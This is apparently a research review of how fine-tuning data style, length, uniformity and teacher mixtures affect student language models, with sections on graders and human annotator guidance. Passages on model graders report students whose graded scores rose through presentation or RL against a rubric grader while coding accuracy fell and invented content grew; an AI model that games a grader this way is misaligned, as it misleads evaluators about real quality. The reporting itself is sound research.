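The student got much worse when trained on the teacher's answers but improved when trained on TESSY's, even though the teacher wrote about 78 percent of the tokens in TESSY's answers. Training on the student's own best answers had little effect, presumably because they contained little that was new. A separate experiment on 3,000 science questions kept only responses with correct answers. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 2.72 points with TESSY and fell by 5.11 with the teacher's responses.

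The researchers also tried the much simpler approach of showing the teacher one of the student's answers and telling it to write in that style. The teacher's final answers then looked very similar to the student's to human readers, but training on them still severely hurt the student's performance on code. The researchers suspect that a prompt can't control the style of the long reasoning before the answer. A demonstration can therefore look to a person like the model's own writing and still be unfamiliar to the model.

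TESSY changed the length of responses as well as their style, making them about 7,600 tokens shorter than the teacher's on average. When the researchers capped responses at 40,000 tokens, TESSY's solved more OJBench problems than the teacher's, so the programming data was probably better as well as more familiar. The harm from the teacher's style also depended on the student. The teacher's answers improved both a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B. Unfamiliar writing is therefore less of a risk for a project that starts from a pretrained model than for one that fine-tunes a finished reasoning model.

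A mismatch between teacher and student need not be about style. In September 2026, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents, using the same questions with answers from three teachers. These are the scores on CL-bench, a test of the same skill:

| Teacher | Teacher's score (%) | Student's score (%) | Teacher's median reasoning (tokens) | Student's median reasoning (tokens) |
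|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, but only by 0.1 points, or about two questions out of 1,899. The teacher whose student did best came from the student's own model family, which fits the familiarity explanation, but the researchers did not measure familiarity. They point instead to the length of the reasoning. Each student copied the length of its teacher's reasoning, and the researchers suggest that Kimi-K3's student learned to reason as briefly as its teacher without being able to do as much with so little reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the students of Qwen3.8-2.4T and GLM-5.2 scored 24.6 and 24.5 percent on CL-bench, so a poor fit at the SFT stage can sometimes be temporary.

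### Telling familiarity and uniformity apart

A single model's answers are usually both familiar and uniform. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, collected human and ChatGPT answers to about 24,000 English questions and nearly 13,000 Chinese ones. They measured the answers' perplexity with GPT-2 models, which are much older and smaller than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers clustered at low perplexity, while human answers had higher perplexity on average and a long tail of very high values. Replacing the human answers with ChatGPT's would therefore have lowered both the average perplexity and its spread, even for an unrelated student model.

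Both causes predict a gain from such a replacement, so an experiment has to separate them by design. One could start from a student's own attempts at a set of prompts, several per prompt, with any errors corrected by minimal edits. From these, one could make four datasets:

| | Uniform | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | For each prompt, the attempt closest to one chosen layout and tone | For each prompt, an attempt in a different layout and tone |
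| Unfamiliar | The uniform attempts, with common phrases replaced by the same rare ones throughout | The varied attempts, with a different set of rare phrases in each response |

In the unfamiliar uniform set, every "because" might become "inasmuch as", while the unfamiliar varied set might use "inasmuch as" in one response and "seeing that" in the next. At each level of familiarity, the uniform and varied sets would need the same average perplexity, length and accuracy. If only familiarity matters, the familiar sets should produce better students than the unfamiliar ones, and uniformity should make little difference. If uniformity matters, the uniform set should produce better students at both levels. If uniformity helps only because it makes a strange style familiar sooner, its advantage should appear mainly in the unfamiliar sets.

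When good writers adapt their form to the prompt, their demonstrations most resemble the familiar varied set, because paragraphs, short lists and brief direct answers are all common in pretraining data. A project produces the unfamiliar uniform set when all its writers follow an unusual style guide.

No study here has run all four conditions, but one comparison in the TESSY experiments made the data more familiar to the student and less uniform at the same time, by replacing half of the teacher's answers with the student's own. The student trained on this mixture did better on three of the four programming tests than the one trained on the teacher's answers alone, though it still did worse than before fine-tuning. This suggests that uniformity is not the main influence, but only tentatively, because the student's answers also differed from the teacher's in content.

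### Length

Longer demonstrations can raise scores in two ways. Each one contains more tokens to learn from, and a model trained on them learns to write longer answers, which many graders prefer. If a house style prescribes fuller answers, either effect could be mistaken for a benefit of uniform style.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, chose demonstrations by length alone. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest responses from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 model-written demonstrations. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 1,030 prompts with those of a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations. It preferred the model trained on long responses in 46.3 percent of cases and the LIMA model in 28.3 percent, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 also preferred the model trained on long responses when the base model was Mistral 7B, but with Llama 2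 13B it preferred the LIMA model, by 44.3 to 36.2 percent.

Longer answers can't explain the wins over LIMA. With Llama 2 7B, both models wrote about 220 tokens on average, although LIMA's demonstrations were twice as long. The Alpaca responses came from a single model, so they were probably more uniform and more familiar than LIMA's, and either property may have contributed. But having one author was clearly not enough. All of Alpaca came from that model, yet the student trained on the full dataset won only 15.2 percent of comparisons with the one trained on the 1,000 longest responses and lost 72.4 percent.

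Length matters more in comparisons with datasets of short responses. Zhao and colleagues repeated two of these with Mistral 7B after adding instructions to the prompts that brought the answers to similar lengths. One rival was the full Alpaca dataset, and the other was the 1,000 Alpaca responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated highest:

| Rival dataset | Lead of the 1,000 longest, usual prompts (points) | Lead at similar length (points) |
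|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 responses | 69.3 | 33.1 |
| 1,000 highest-rated | 52.9 | 13.4 |

The lead is the share of wins minus the share of losses. Controlling length removed about half of it in one case and three-quarters in the other. The researchers rightly present the remaining lead as evidence that their result is not an artefact of length, but length evidently accounted for a large part of the original lead. The instructions may also have affected the answers in other ways, since they made one model write more than it normally would and another write less.

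Extra length doesn't reliably help on tests with definite answers. In the 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, Mistral reached 30.2 percent accuracy on algebra after training on ordinary solutions from GPT-4, which averaged 329 tokens. Training on GPT-4's step-by-step solutions, which averaged 452 tokens, gave 23.9 percent. But length can help when a model needs space to reason. When *Learning to Learn from Context* added a penalty for long reasoning to the reinforcement learning stage, median reasoning length fell from 10,481 tokens to 4,012 and the CL-bench score fell from 24.6 to 20.9 percent.

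Length is a poor explanation for SCAR's gain from rewriting LIMA's human answers, since the rewrites seem to have been shorter than the originals.

### What graders reward

A grader can raise the win rate of a well-presented model without ever preferring a wrong answer to a right one. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly, independently of each other, and that one of them has learned a layout the grader likes. In a quarter of comparisons only the first model is right, in another quarter only the second is, and the grader always picks the right answer. In the remaining half, both are right or both are wrong, and the grader picks the preferred layout 80 percent of the time. The model with that layout then wins

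$$0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$$

or 65 percent of comparisons, with no advantage in accuracy. On open-ended questions, where graders often can't tell which answer is right, presentation can count for even more.

In an early example, a 2023 study that Zhao and colleagues summarise, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned other models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses. Both people and model graders rated the imitators' answers nearly as highly as ChatGPT's own. On standard language benchmarks, however, the imitators were no better than the models they started from, and some were worse. The maths result from Raghavendra and colleagues fits this pattern, since GPT-4o strongly preferred a LIMA-trained model that was right far less often.

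In Zhao and colleagues' own data, changing how responses were presented improved results. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to criticise each of the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses and then write a better one with the same content, and suggested adjusting the detail or adding bullet points. Training Llama 2 7B on the rewritten responses instead of the originals raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test graded by a model, from 3.16 to 6.00 percent. The answers stayed about the same length, so length does not explain the gain. Average accuracy on four tests with fixed answers rose from 54.1 to 56.4 percent, mostly because of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, rose by only 1.1 points.

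The two scales aren't directly comparable, because a win rate near zero can double when only a few answers in a hundred change. But graders and fixed-answer tests can rank datasets differently. Before the rewriting, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest responses to the LIMA model, even though the LIMA model had higher average accuracy on the tests, 55.9 against 54.1 percent.

People don't always share these tastes. Guo and colleagues asked volunteers who often used ChatGPT to imagine they had asked a question, then choose the more helpful of two answers, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT. They chose ChatGPT's in 57 percent of the English pairs overall and 60 percent of those on finance, but only 23 percent of those on medicine. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's medical answers were too long, while doctors gave straightforward advice. The test used only about 30 questions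 per subject, and the answers differed in content as well as form. Still, a house style based on the form of the preferred finance answers could easily have made the medical answers worse.

Training a model against a grader can push it further toward answers that the grader scores highly. In the reinforcement learning stage of *Learning to Learn from Context*, one model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met. The median length of final answers grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens. The score on CL-bench, which a different model graded in a similar way, rose from 22.8 to 24.6 percent. But the trained model failed criteria about avoiding invented content somewhat more often, and its score on OJBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 40.5 to 37.5 percent. This stage changed the reward rather than the demonstrations, but it shows that a model's graded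 quality can rise while it produces working code less often.

### Graded chat and executed code

The gains from model-written demonstrations persist on tests that run a model's code and check the output, where prose style can't affect the score, so they aren't only a matter of presentation. In the comparison of human solutions with GPT-4's, Mistral solved 39 more of the 500 MBPP problems after training on GPT-4's. It also solved about seven more of the 164 HumanEval problems, which could be chance. Llama 2 gained only one problem on MBPP and two on HumanEval. The differences on code between training on TESSY's responses and training on the teacher's were much larger, at 14 to 22 points. Training on familiar writing can therefore make a model more accurate as well as more pleasant to read, though how much depends heavily on the student.

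The evidence for uniformity looks weaker when programs do the grading. SCAR's more uniform rewrites raised the win rate on chat but not pass@1 on the full set of coding questions. Its direct answers, which were also more familiar on open questions, raised both. This is roughly what we would expect if familiarity helps on both kinds of test and the grader's taste raises chat scores further. However, code is a narrow test and would not reveal a benefit that appears only in prose.

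To test whether a house style improves the substance of answers or only their presentation, a developer can have another model rewrite the answers of both the house-style model and the comparison model in the same layout and tone, check that the content is unchanged, and then give the rewritten answers to the grader. If the house-style model wins 60 percent of the original comparisons but 50 percent of the rewritten ones, the house style has improved presentation and little else. That may still be worthwhile if users like the result, but a layout instruction in the prompt would give them the same benefit if the model follows it reliably.

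## Experiments that mix demonstrations from several models

In the largest experiments that mixed sources, student models trained on demonstrations from several models did much better after RL than those trained on demonstrations from one. Most of the gain probably came from varied solutions rather than varied wording, so the results are a stronger argument for letting writers choose their own approach than for dropping a house style.

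Demonstrations from several teacher models vary in style, like the work of a team of writers without a house style, because each model has its own habits of wording and its own way of tackling a problem. Teacher models are easier to study than a team of people because researchers can give them all the same prompts, discard wrong answers automatically and keep the number of demonstrations constant. Comparisons between human and model answers rarely have all three controls. Length and familiarity can still differ from teacher to teacher.

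### From one teacher to twelve

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compared copies of the same pretrained model that differed only in which models had written their demonstrations. One copy trained on correct solutions from a single teacher, an open reasoning model, and another trained on the same number of correct solutions from several such teachers. Both then went through the same RL stage and the same tests. The SFT prompts came from RLVE, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers.

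For Qwen3-4B-Base, using twelve teachers instead of one raised pass@64 by about 18 points on held-out puzzles from Enigmata, a different collection that also supplied the puzzles for RL. Increasing the number of SFT puzzle types from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points when the number of teachers stayed the same, and less than half a point with twelve teachers. A smaller test with Qwen3-1.7B also compared twelve teachers with one, giving every prompt twelve solutions in both conditions. After RL, the student with twelve teachers solved 35.2 percent of 125 problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 28.0 percent for the student with one teacher, a difference of nine problems.

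The advantage also appeared in maths. These are the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on two maths tests after SFT on puzzles and RL on maths problems:

| Test | Types of puzzle in SFT | Pass@1, one teacher (%) | Pass@1, twelve teachers (%) | Pass@64, one teacher (%) | Pass@64, twelve teachers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 16 | 34 | 65 | 81 | 83 |
| Minerva | 16 | 14 | 27 | 54 | 65 |
| MATH-500 | 399 | 46 | 71 | 82 | 89 |
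| Minerva | 399 | 17 | 31 | 53 | 61 |

The largest gain was in the first row, where pass@1 rose from 34.14 to 65.08 percent. Pass@64 rose by only about two points, so the student with one teacher could solve nearly as many of the problems but did so much less reliably. Part of the difference may be due to length, because answers had to fit within 8,192 tokens and a student that had learned to reason for longer would have scored badly even if its reasoning was sound. In a separate evaluation with a limit of 32,768 tokens, students with twelve teachers still scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

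A more serious problem is that the identity of the teachers changed along with their number. Zhang and colleagues put the teachers in a fixed order and used the first one, the first two and so on, so the single teacher in these comparisons was always DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. If it was a poor teacher for these students, adding almost any other model would have helped.

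More teachers did not always give better results. In one series with Qwen3-1.7B, the average pass@1 on four maths tests was 30.36 percent with two teachers and 21.48 percent with five. In another, on problems that combine several mathematical skills, pass@64 was 37.4 percent with one teacher, 48.3 percent with two and 46.4 percent with five. The second teacher on the list, Qwen3-8B, comes from the student's own model family. It may simply have suited the student better than the first, and the later additions may have diluted its contribution.

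Teacher-student fit can't easily explain all the results, because a mixture of twelve teachers also beat Qwen3-14B alone as the teacher of Qwen3-1.7B, even though those two models belong to the same family. A better test would train a separate student on each of the twelve teachers, then compare the student trained on the mixture with the average and the best of those students. It would also need repeated runs, since each condition in the comparisons of teachers had only one. The results are consistent across tests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many of the comparisons reuse the same few trained models.

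### Choosing varied solutions from one pool

Zhang and colleagues then varied the solutions directly instead of the number of teachers. They selected two sets of equal size from one pool of solutions, one with "routes" as varied as possible and one with routes as similar as possible. A route is the sequence of reasoning steps from problem to answer, which is part of what this report calls approach.

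To compare routes, they turned each solution into a list of numbers called a fingerprint. A program splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one as, for example, a computation, a check, a new idea or a return to an earlier point. The fingerprint records how often each kind of step occurs, which kinds follow each other and how the reasoning branches. For the varied set, the program first groups similar fingerprints. Within each group, it repeatedly adds the solution whose nearest neighbour among those already chosen is farthest away:

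$$\text{next} = \arg\max_{i \notin S}\; \min_{j \in S}\; \lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert$$

Here $S$ is the set chosen so far and $\phi_i$ is the fingerprint of solution $i$. Suppose five fingerprints lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, and the program must choose three. It starts with 3, which is the average, then takes 9 and then 0. The similar set is 1, 2 and 3, the three nearest the average.

The main result is for OLMo3-7B, which trained on 50,000 solutions to puzzles of 64 types and then went through RL on 384 types. On the types missing from SFT, pass@8 was 16.9 points higher after training on the varied set. The student trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 test questions that the other missed, and missed only 53 that the other solved. These figures imply that the two students solved about 2,300 and 1,220 of the 5,682 questions, respectively.

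Two features of the design probably enlarge this effect. First, the similar set is much narrower than anything a developer would normally use. When applied to three public collections of reasoning data, the researchers' method raised average scores by 1.2 to 10.8 percent in relative terms compared with random selection and several other methods. Second, the program selected from the pool as a whole rather than prompt by prompt, so the two sets also differed in the prompts they contained. In one pair of 50,000-solution sets, 5,910 prompts had at least two solutions in the varied set, compared with 10,482 in the similar set. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a better spread of problems.

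The second concern applies less to the results on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, because every prompt is the same kind of task. OLMo3-7B solved 53.6 percent of 500 new boards at least once in 64 attempts after training on varied solutions, and 31.4 percent after training on similar solutions. The boards in the two training sets may still have differed in difficulty.

In the experiment most relevant to a house style, a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, wrote the entire pool. Selecting varied solutions from it still raised pass@8 after RL by 3.39 to 6.17 points across ten maths competitions, depending on how many solutions the student trained on. The solutions all shared one model's verbal habits, so the student evidently benefited from varied approaches even when they were written in one style.

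Form may still have varied somewhat. For the puzzles, the program identified steps by their wording, so two solutions with the same logic but different connecting phrases could have different fingerprints. On a set of maths problems where the fingerprint came mostly from labels for mathematical steps and strategies, varied selection still scored higher, at 45.4 percent against 39.4 percent on pass@64. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come from wording alone.

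### Why variety might matter more after RL

The test with two search strategies found that a mixture was about as accurate as a single strategy after SFT. Zhang and colleagues propose a reason why mixed demonstrations could nevertheless help once RL begins. In the kind of RL they used, the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, and the training signal for an attempt depends on how its reward $r_g$ compares with the rest of the group:

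$$\hat A_g = \frac{r_g - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average $\bar r$, and the prompt contributes no reward signal. The model learns only from prompts with a mixture of successes and failures. With $G$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of a mixture is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose one model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the others. Its accuracy is 50 percent, but none of its groups mix correct and incorrect attempts, so it has nothing to learn from. A second model solves the first half 90 percent of the time and the second half 5 percent of the time. Its accuracy is 47.5 percent, but with eight attempts per prompt, about 45 percent of its groups are mixed. A student that has learned several approaches might be more like the second model, since it will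 occasionally try one that works on a problem it usually fails.

The direct evidence for this account is thin. Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo3-7B after SFT and before RL, with eight attempts at each of 64 maths prompts. The student trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 prompts (54.7 percent), and the student trained on similar solutions had them on 30 (46.9 percent). That difference could easily be chance. Before this fine-tuning, the model had mixed results on 33 prompts. A larger set of puzzles showed the same pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether the extra mixed groups cause the later gains. They suggest filtering the prompts so that both students get the same number of mixed groups during RL. If the account is right, most of the advantage should then disappear.

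### A ranking that reversed after RL

If varied demonstrations pay off mainly during RL, a developer who tests models only after SFT could choose the wrong dataset. This seems to have been a real possibility for Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TelecomGPT-R1*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to reason about telecommunications, first with SFT and then with 100 steps of RL. They compared their own multi-teacher data with data of the same size from one general-purpose teacher, and tested the student on telecom maths and on finding the causes of network faults:

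| Demonstrations | Maths after SFT (%) | Faults after SFT (%) | Maths after RL (%) | Faults after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 72.0 | 59.0 | 65.2 | 72.9 |
| Several teachers | 68.0 | 42.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

After SFT, the student trained on single-teacher data scored 4 points higher on maths and 17 points higher on faults than the student trained on multi-teacher data. After RL, it scored 9.8 points lower on maths and 2.1 points lower on faults. The reversal was clearest in maths, where RL improved the multi-teacher student and made the single-teacher student worse. On faults, RL improved both students, but the multi-teacher student gained more.

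Wang and colleagues credit the diversity of teachers, but the datasets also differed in other ways. For their own data, they used a different method for each kind of problem, running code to check the maths solutions and basing the fault analyses on a fixed set of diagnostic rules. The single teacher wrote all its reasoning from one generic prompt. They called its data "BadCoT" (bad chain of thought), which suggests a weak baseline rather than the best one teacher could do. Better-checked reasoning could account for the result even if one model had written all of it.

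The RL method also affected the size of the reversal. With a simpler version of RL, the multi-teacher student scored 51.0 percent on faults, lower than the single-teacher student had scored before any RL. The final version skipped groups in which every attempt had the same result, so more of the training went to problems the student solved only sometimes.

The better dataset combined several teachers with a strict layout for at least one type of task. Every fault analysis had three labelled parts, for the calculation, the rules that applied and the answer. Wang and colleagues also limited how far RL could move the model from its state after SFT, partly to preserve such layouts. A team would get a similar dataset if it prescribed a form wherever a task needed one and let the writers' reasoning vary.

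### A mixture that lowered scores

The clearest contrary result comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*. They took 1,000 questions with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and had the same model write a reversed version of each. Where the original might ask for the energy of a gas molecule at a given temperature, the reversed question would give the energy and ask for the temperature. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on the original questions, the reversed ones or both. These are the average scores on two maths tests and one science test:

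| Student | Original only (%) | Reversed only (%) | Half of each (%) | All of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 25.9 | 27.5 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| 7B | 42.6 | 46.6 | 40.3 | 31.5 |
| 14B | 50.6 | 57.4 | not reported | 53.6 |

If mixing did no harm, the 7B student trained on half of each should have scored around 44.6 percent, the average of the two unmixed conditions. It scored 4.3 points less. This comparison is a little unfair to the mixture, which used only 500 of the original questions and so covered fewer underlying problems. The student trained on everything didn't have this disadvantage, but its accuracy on MATH-500 was only 56.0 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the student trained on the original questions alone. That difference is far too large to come from the choice of test questions.

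The harm largely disappeared in the biggest student, a 14B model, which scored 53.6 percent after training on everything, almost exactly the average of the two separate conditions. Smaller models may have more trouble distinguishing two similar kinds of task. Deng and colleagues found some support for this when they measured the probability that a 7B or 14B student assigned to the right response and to the response for the reversed question. After mixed training, the two responses were nearly equally likely.

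A question and its reversal share most of their subject matter but need different answers, so the risk of confusion is much greater than when two writers answer the same question in different layouts. Even so, the experiment is a warning that a mixture can do serious damage when training sets are small and the model has to tell closely related cases apart.

The next stage of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), reduced the damage. DPO trains a model to favour one response over another. It raised the score of the 7B student trained on everything from 31.5 to 38.6 percent, while the student trained on the original questions fell from 42.6 to 40.3. The gap between them shrank from 11 points to less than 2. DPO differs from the RL in the telecom experiment, and it helped the mixed student here by rewarding the distinction that student had failed to learn.

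### Mixing long and short reasoning

Length is one of the most visible differences between teachers, and a mixture of lengths can work well when the prompt indicates which to use. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, started with 1,000 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They had another model shorten the reasoning while keeping its structure, which gave them 984 usable short versions. During training, the prompt asked for "detailed" thinking before a long solution and "brief" thinking before a short one. The researchers reduced the number of passes over the larger mixed dataset, so every student saw about the same number of examples. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

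| Training data | Instruction at test time | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | Usual | 92.4 | 53.3 | 59.1 |
| Short only | Usual | 82.6 | 16.7 | 49.0 |
| Mixed | Detailed | 92.6 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| Mixed | Brief | 81.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| Mixed | In between | 94.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |

The last row is the paper's main result. When instructed to think for an "appropriate" time, the mixed student scored slightly higher than the long-only student and wrote answers about half as long. The score gains are small (6.7 points on AIME 2024 is two questions out of 30), so the shorter answers are the more convincing benefit.

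The two rows above it are more informative about mixing. When Yu and colleagues asked for detailed thinking, the mixed student did about as well as the one trained only on long solutions, although it had seen only half as many of them. When they asked for brief thinking, it did about as well as the one trained only on short solutions. A developer could similarly label the demonstrations that follow a house style and request that style when it is wanted. This experiment doesn't show that a student would have done as well without the labels.

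Labels may matter because, without them, a student can produce something between the two styles. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students trained on a mixture of long and short reasoning gave answers averaging 1,249 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on long reasoning and 576 after training on short. A student that chose the long style about a quarter of the time would produce the same average, so the average alone isn't evidence of blending. But the paper also includes an answer that considered alternatives, as the long solutions did, while staying fairly short. It was correct, whereas the student trained on long reasoning failed to stop and the one trained on short reasoning got the answer wrong. If such blending is common, the theoretical picture of a model that settles into one style per answer is too simple, at least for small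 models.

### Students inherit their teachers' habits

More variety is not always better, because some approaches are bad. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Both wrote solutions to the same 500,000 or so maths problems, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. All four students they tested did better when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions, by about 5 points for three Qwen models and by 21 for Llama 3.1 8B.

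The researchers attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. They had a separate model label each step in the solutions. A third of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's, and DeepSeek-R1 followed a proposal with another proposal more often than with a deduction. After training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, Qwen3-8B also tended to move from idea to idea without working them out.

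The students found DeepSeek-R1's solutions more familiar and easier to predict, but learned less from them. The training loss levelled off at 0.2 to 0.3 on these solutions, compared with about 0.6 on GPT-OSS-120B's. With only 5,000 problems, Yang and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for Llama 3.1 8B, which learned far more from DeepSeek-R1. An unfamiliar style may be a handicap in a small dataset that 500,000 demonstrations are enough to overcome. The two experiments may also have used different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

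Li, Xi and colleagues then reduced the variety. They ranked DeepSeek-R1's solutions by how many steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", and trained Qwen3-8B on each half separately. Training on the half with fewer such steps gave an average score of 59.6 percent, compared with 57.4 for the full set and 56.2 for the other half. Both halves varied less than the full set in this respect, but only one gave a better score, so the effect of narrowing the set depended on which solutions the researchers kept.

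These scores were measured after SFT but before RL. A student that tries many ideas may be inefficient at that point but give RL more approaches to reinforce, and the telecom results show that a ranking can change after RL. Until someone runs RL on the two halves, it is unclear whether the branching solutions harm the student or add useful variety. It is safer for writers to allow different approaches but reject solutions that wander, even if they reach the right answer.

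### From solutions to prose

The proposed mechanism for the gains after RL requires some attempts at a prompt to succeed and others to fail. A program that checks a maths answer ignores wording, so two versions of one solution with different openings and layouts will both pass or both fail. Varying only the form of demonstrations therefore shouldn't create many more groups with mixed results in that kind of training. It could do so where a grader scores prose, because the grader might score a plain paragraph higher than a list. RL could then teach the model which form suits which prompt. It couldn't do this if every attempt followed one house style, because the scores would contain no information about the alternatives.

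Tests closer to ordinary use show less benefit. On the public reasoning collections, Zhang and colleagues found that the varied selection improved maths and science scores, but not how well models followed instructions about the form of an answer. On one test of this, models trained on the varied selection scored 0.6 points lower than those trained on the similar selection for one collection, and 1.0 lower for another. These differences are small and come from single runs, and there was little reason to expect a gain because the varied selection was meant to vary reasoning.

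If the results carry over to prose at all, they apply most directly to what an answer recommends or argues. For the question about whether an egg is fresh, a team could collect two demonstrations that describe the float test in different styles, or two in the house style, one that describes floating the egg and one that describes cracking it. The second pair would teach the model two ways to solve the problem, the kind of variety that helped in these experiments.

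## Evidence from human writers and the guidance they are given

Demonstrations written by a team vary because different prompts need different forms and different writers have different habits. A model should learn from the first kind of variation and ignore the second. OpenAI relied heavily on its writers' judgment for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, but its published data doesn't separate the two kinds. Older benchmark research shows that models pick up both the wording of the instructions and individual writers' habits. In a 2026 study, models fine-tuned on teachers' comments learned the teachers' phrases but apparently not when to use them.

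### What writers were told

The guidance for InstructGPT's contractors relied mostly on their judgment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked a team of about 40 contractors to infer what each user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. For implicit aims such as truthfulness, the contractors used written instructions and their own "best judgment". The researchers revised the instructions during the project and answered questions in a shared chat room. They told contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data.

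Much of the quality control came from choosing the writers. Applicants wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff at an average of 6. Applicants also had to agree with the researchers about 75 percent of the time when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text. This kind of selection matters more when a project relies on writers' judgment than when it gives them a checklist, because less skilled writers can follow a checklist.

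The detailed instructions OpenAI published are for people who rate answers, not for people who write them. OpenAI's *following instructions human feedback* repository links to two documents, one for the final evaluations and one for rating toxicity. According to the first, a helpful answer uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask, isn't overly long and doesn't repeat information from the question. In borderline cases, raters should consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. These instructions rule out some faults of form but don't prescribe a layout. They also conflict slightly with LIMA's house style, in which answers often began by acknowledging the question.

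InstructGPT's demonstrations varied greatly in length. Those for contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, with a standard deviation of 76, and the middle half ranged from 9 to 41. Those for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, with a standard deviation of 179. The tasks must explain some of this, since one might be to classify the sentiment of a tweet and another to write a short story. Raters preferred the models trained on these demonstrations to the original GPT-3, so the variation didn't prevent SFT from working. Ouyang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on demonstrations in a uniform style, so it is unclear whether that would have worked better.

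People given broad instructions can judge answers similarly. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons between answers, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed on 77.3 percent. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time. But people who prefer the same answer might write very different answers themselves, so agreement between raters doesn't imply uniform demonstrations.

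The software company Databricks used far more writers for Dolly 2.0, a model it released in 2023. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that the company asked its 5,000 employees for questions and answers, summaries, creative prose and anything else that might be useful. Databricks describes the result as more than 15,000 records in eight categories, written by thousands of employees. It told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia, and it gave them examples for each category. The two prohibitions restrict the content's sources rather than its form, but the examples may have influenced form too.

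Guidance can also combine a house style with broader aims. *Writing great instructions*, an undated guide from the training-data supplier Mercor, lists common components of instructions for annotators, including background on the project, a style guide, a grading rubric and examples. A writer with all of these might have a lot of freedom or almost none, depending on how strict the style guide is and how similar the examples are.

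### How examples can act as a checklist

Examples can make writing more uniform even when no rule requires it. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks for which crowd workers wrote questions after reading instructions with examples. On average, 73 percent of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one pattern of wording, and about 60 percent of the workers' questions had the same pattern. For Quoref, a test of what words in a passage refer to, 36 percent of the examples asked for a name with wording like "What is the name", compared with almost 60 percent of the workers' questions.

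To check whether the examples caused this, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. The students wrote about how long events last and about what words refer to:

| Topic | Most common wording | Share with examples (%) | Share without examples (%) | Distinct patterns with examples | Distinct patterns without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
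| Duration of events | "How long" | 68 | 38 | 4 | 10 |
| What words refer to | "What is the name" | 32 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

This comes close to comparing the two kinds of guidance, because the students without examples had to decide what form a question should take. But neither set of instructions had a checklist, the students wrote short test questions rather than answers to users, and the researchers trained no models on the results. A direct comparison would give the same prompts to two groups of equally skilled writers, one with a checklist and one with judgment-based guidance, and train a model on each group's responses.

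Parmar and colleagues did train models on the original benchmarks. They fine-tuned two sizes of Google's T5 model either on only the questions with the common pattern or on all the questions. These are the average scores, out of 100, on the six benchmarks where they tested both sizes:

| Model | Trained on | Score on questions with the pattern | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Pattern only | 52.6 | 44.0 |
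| T5-base | All questions | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large | Pattern only | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| T5-large | All questions | 54.8 | 53.4 |

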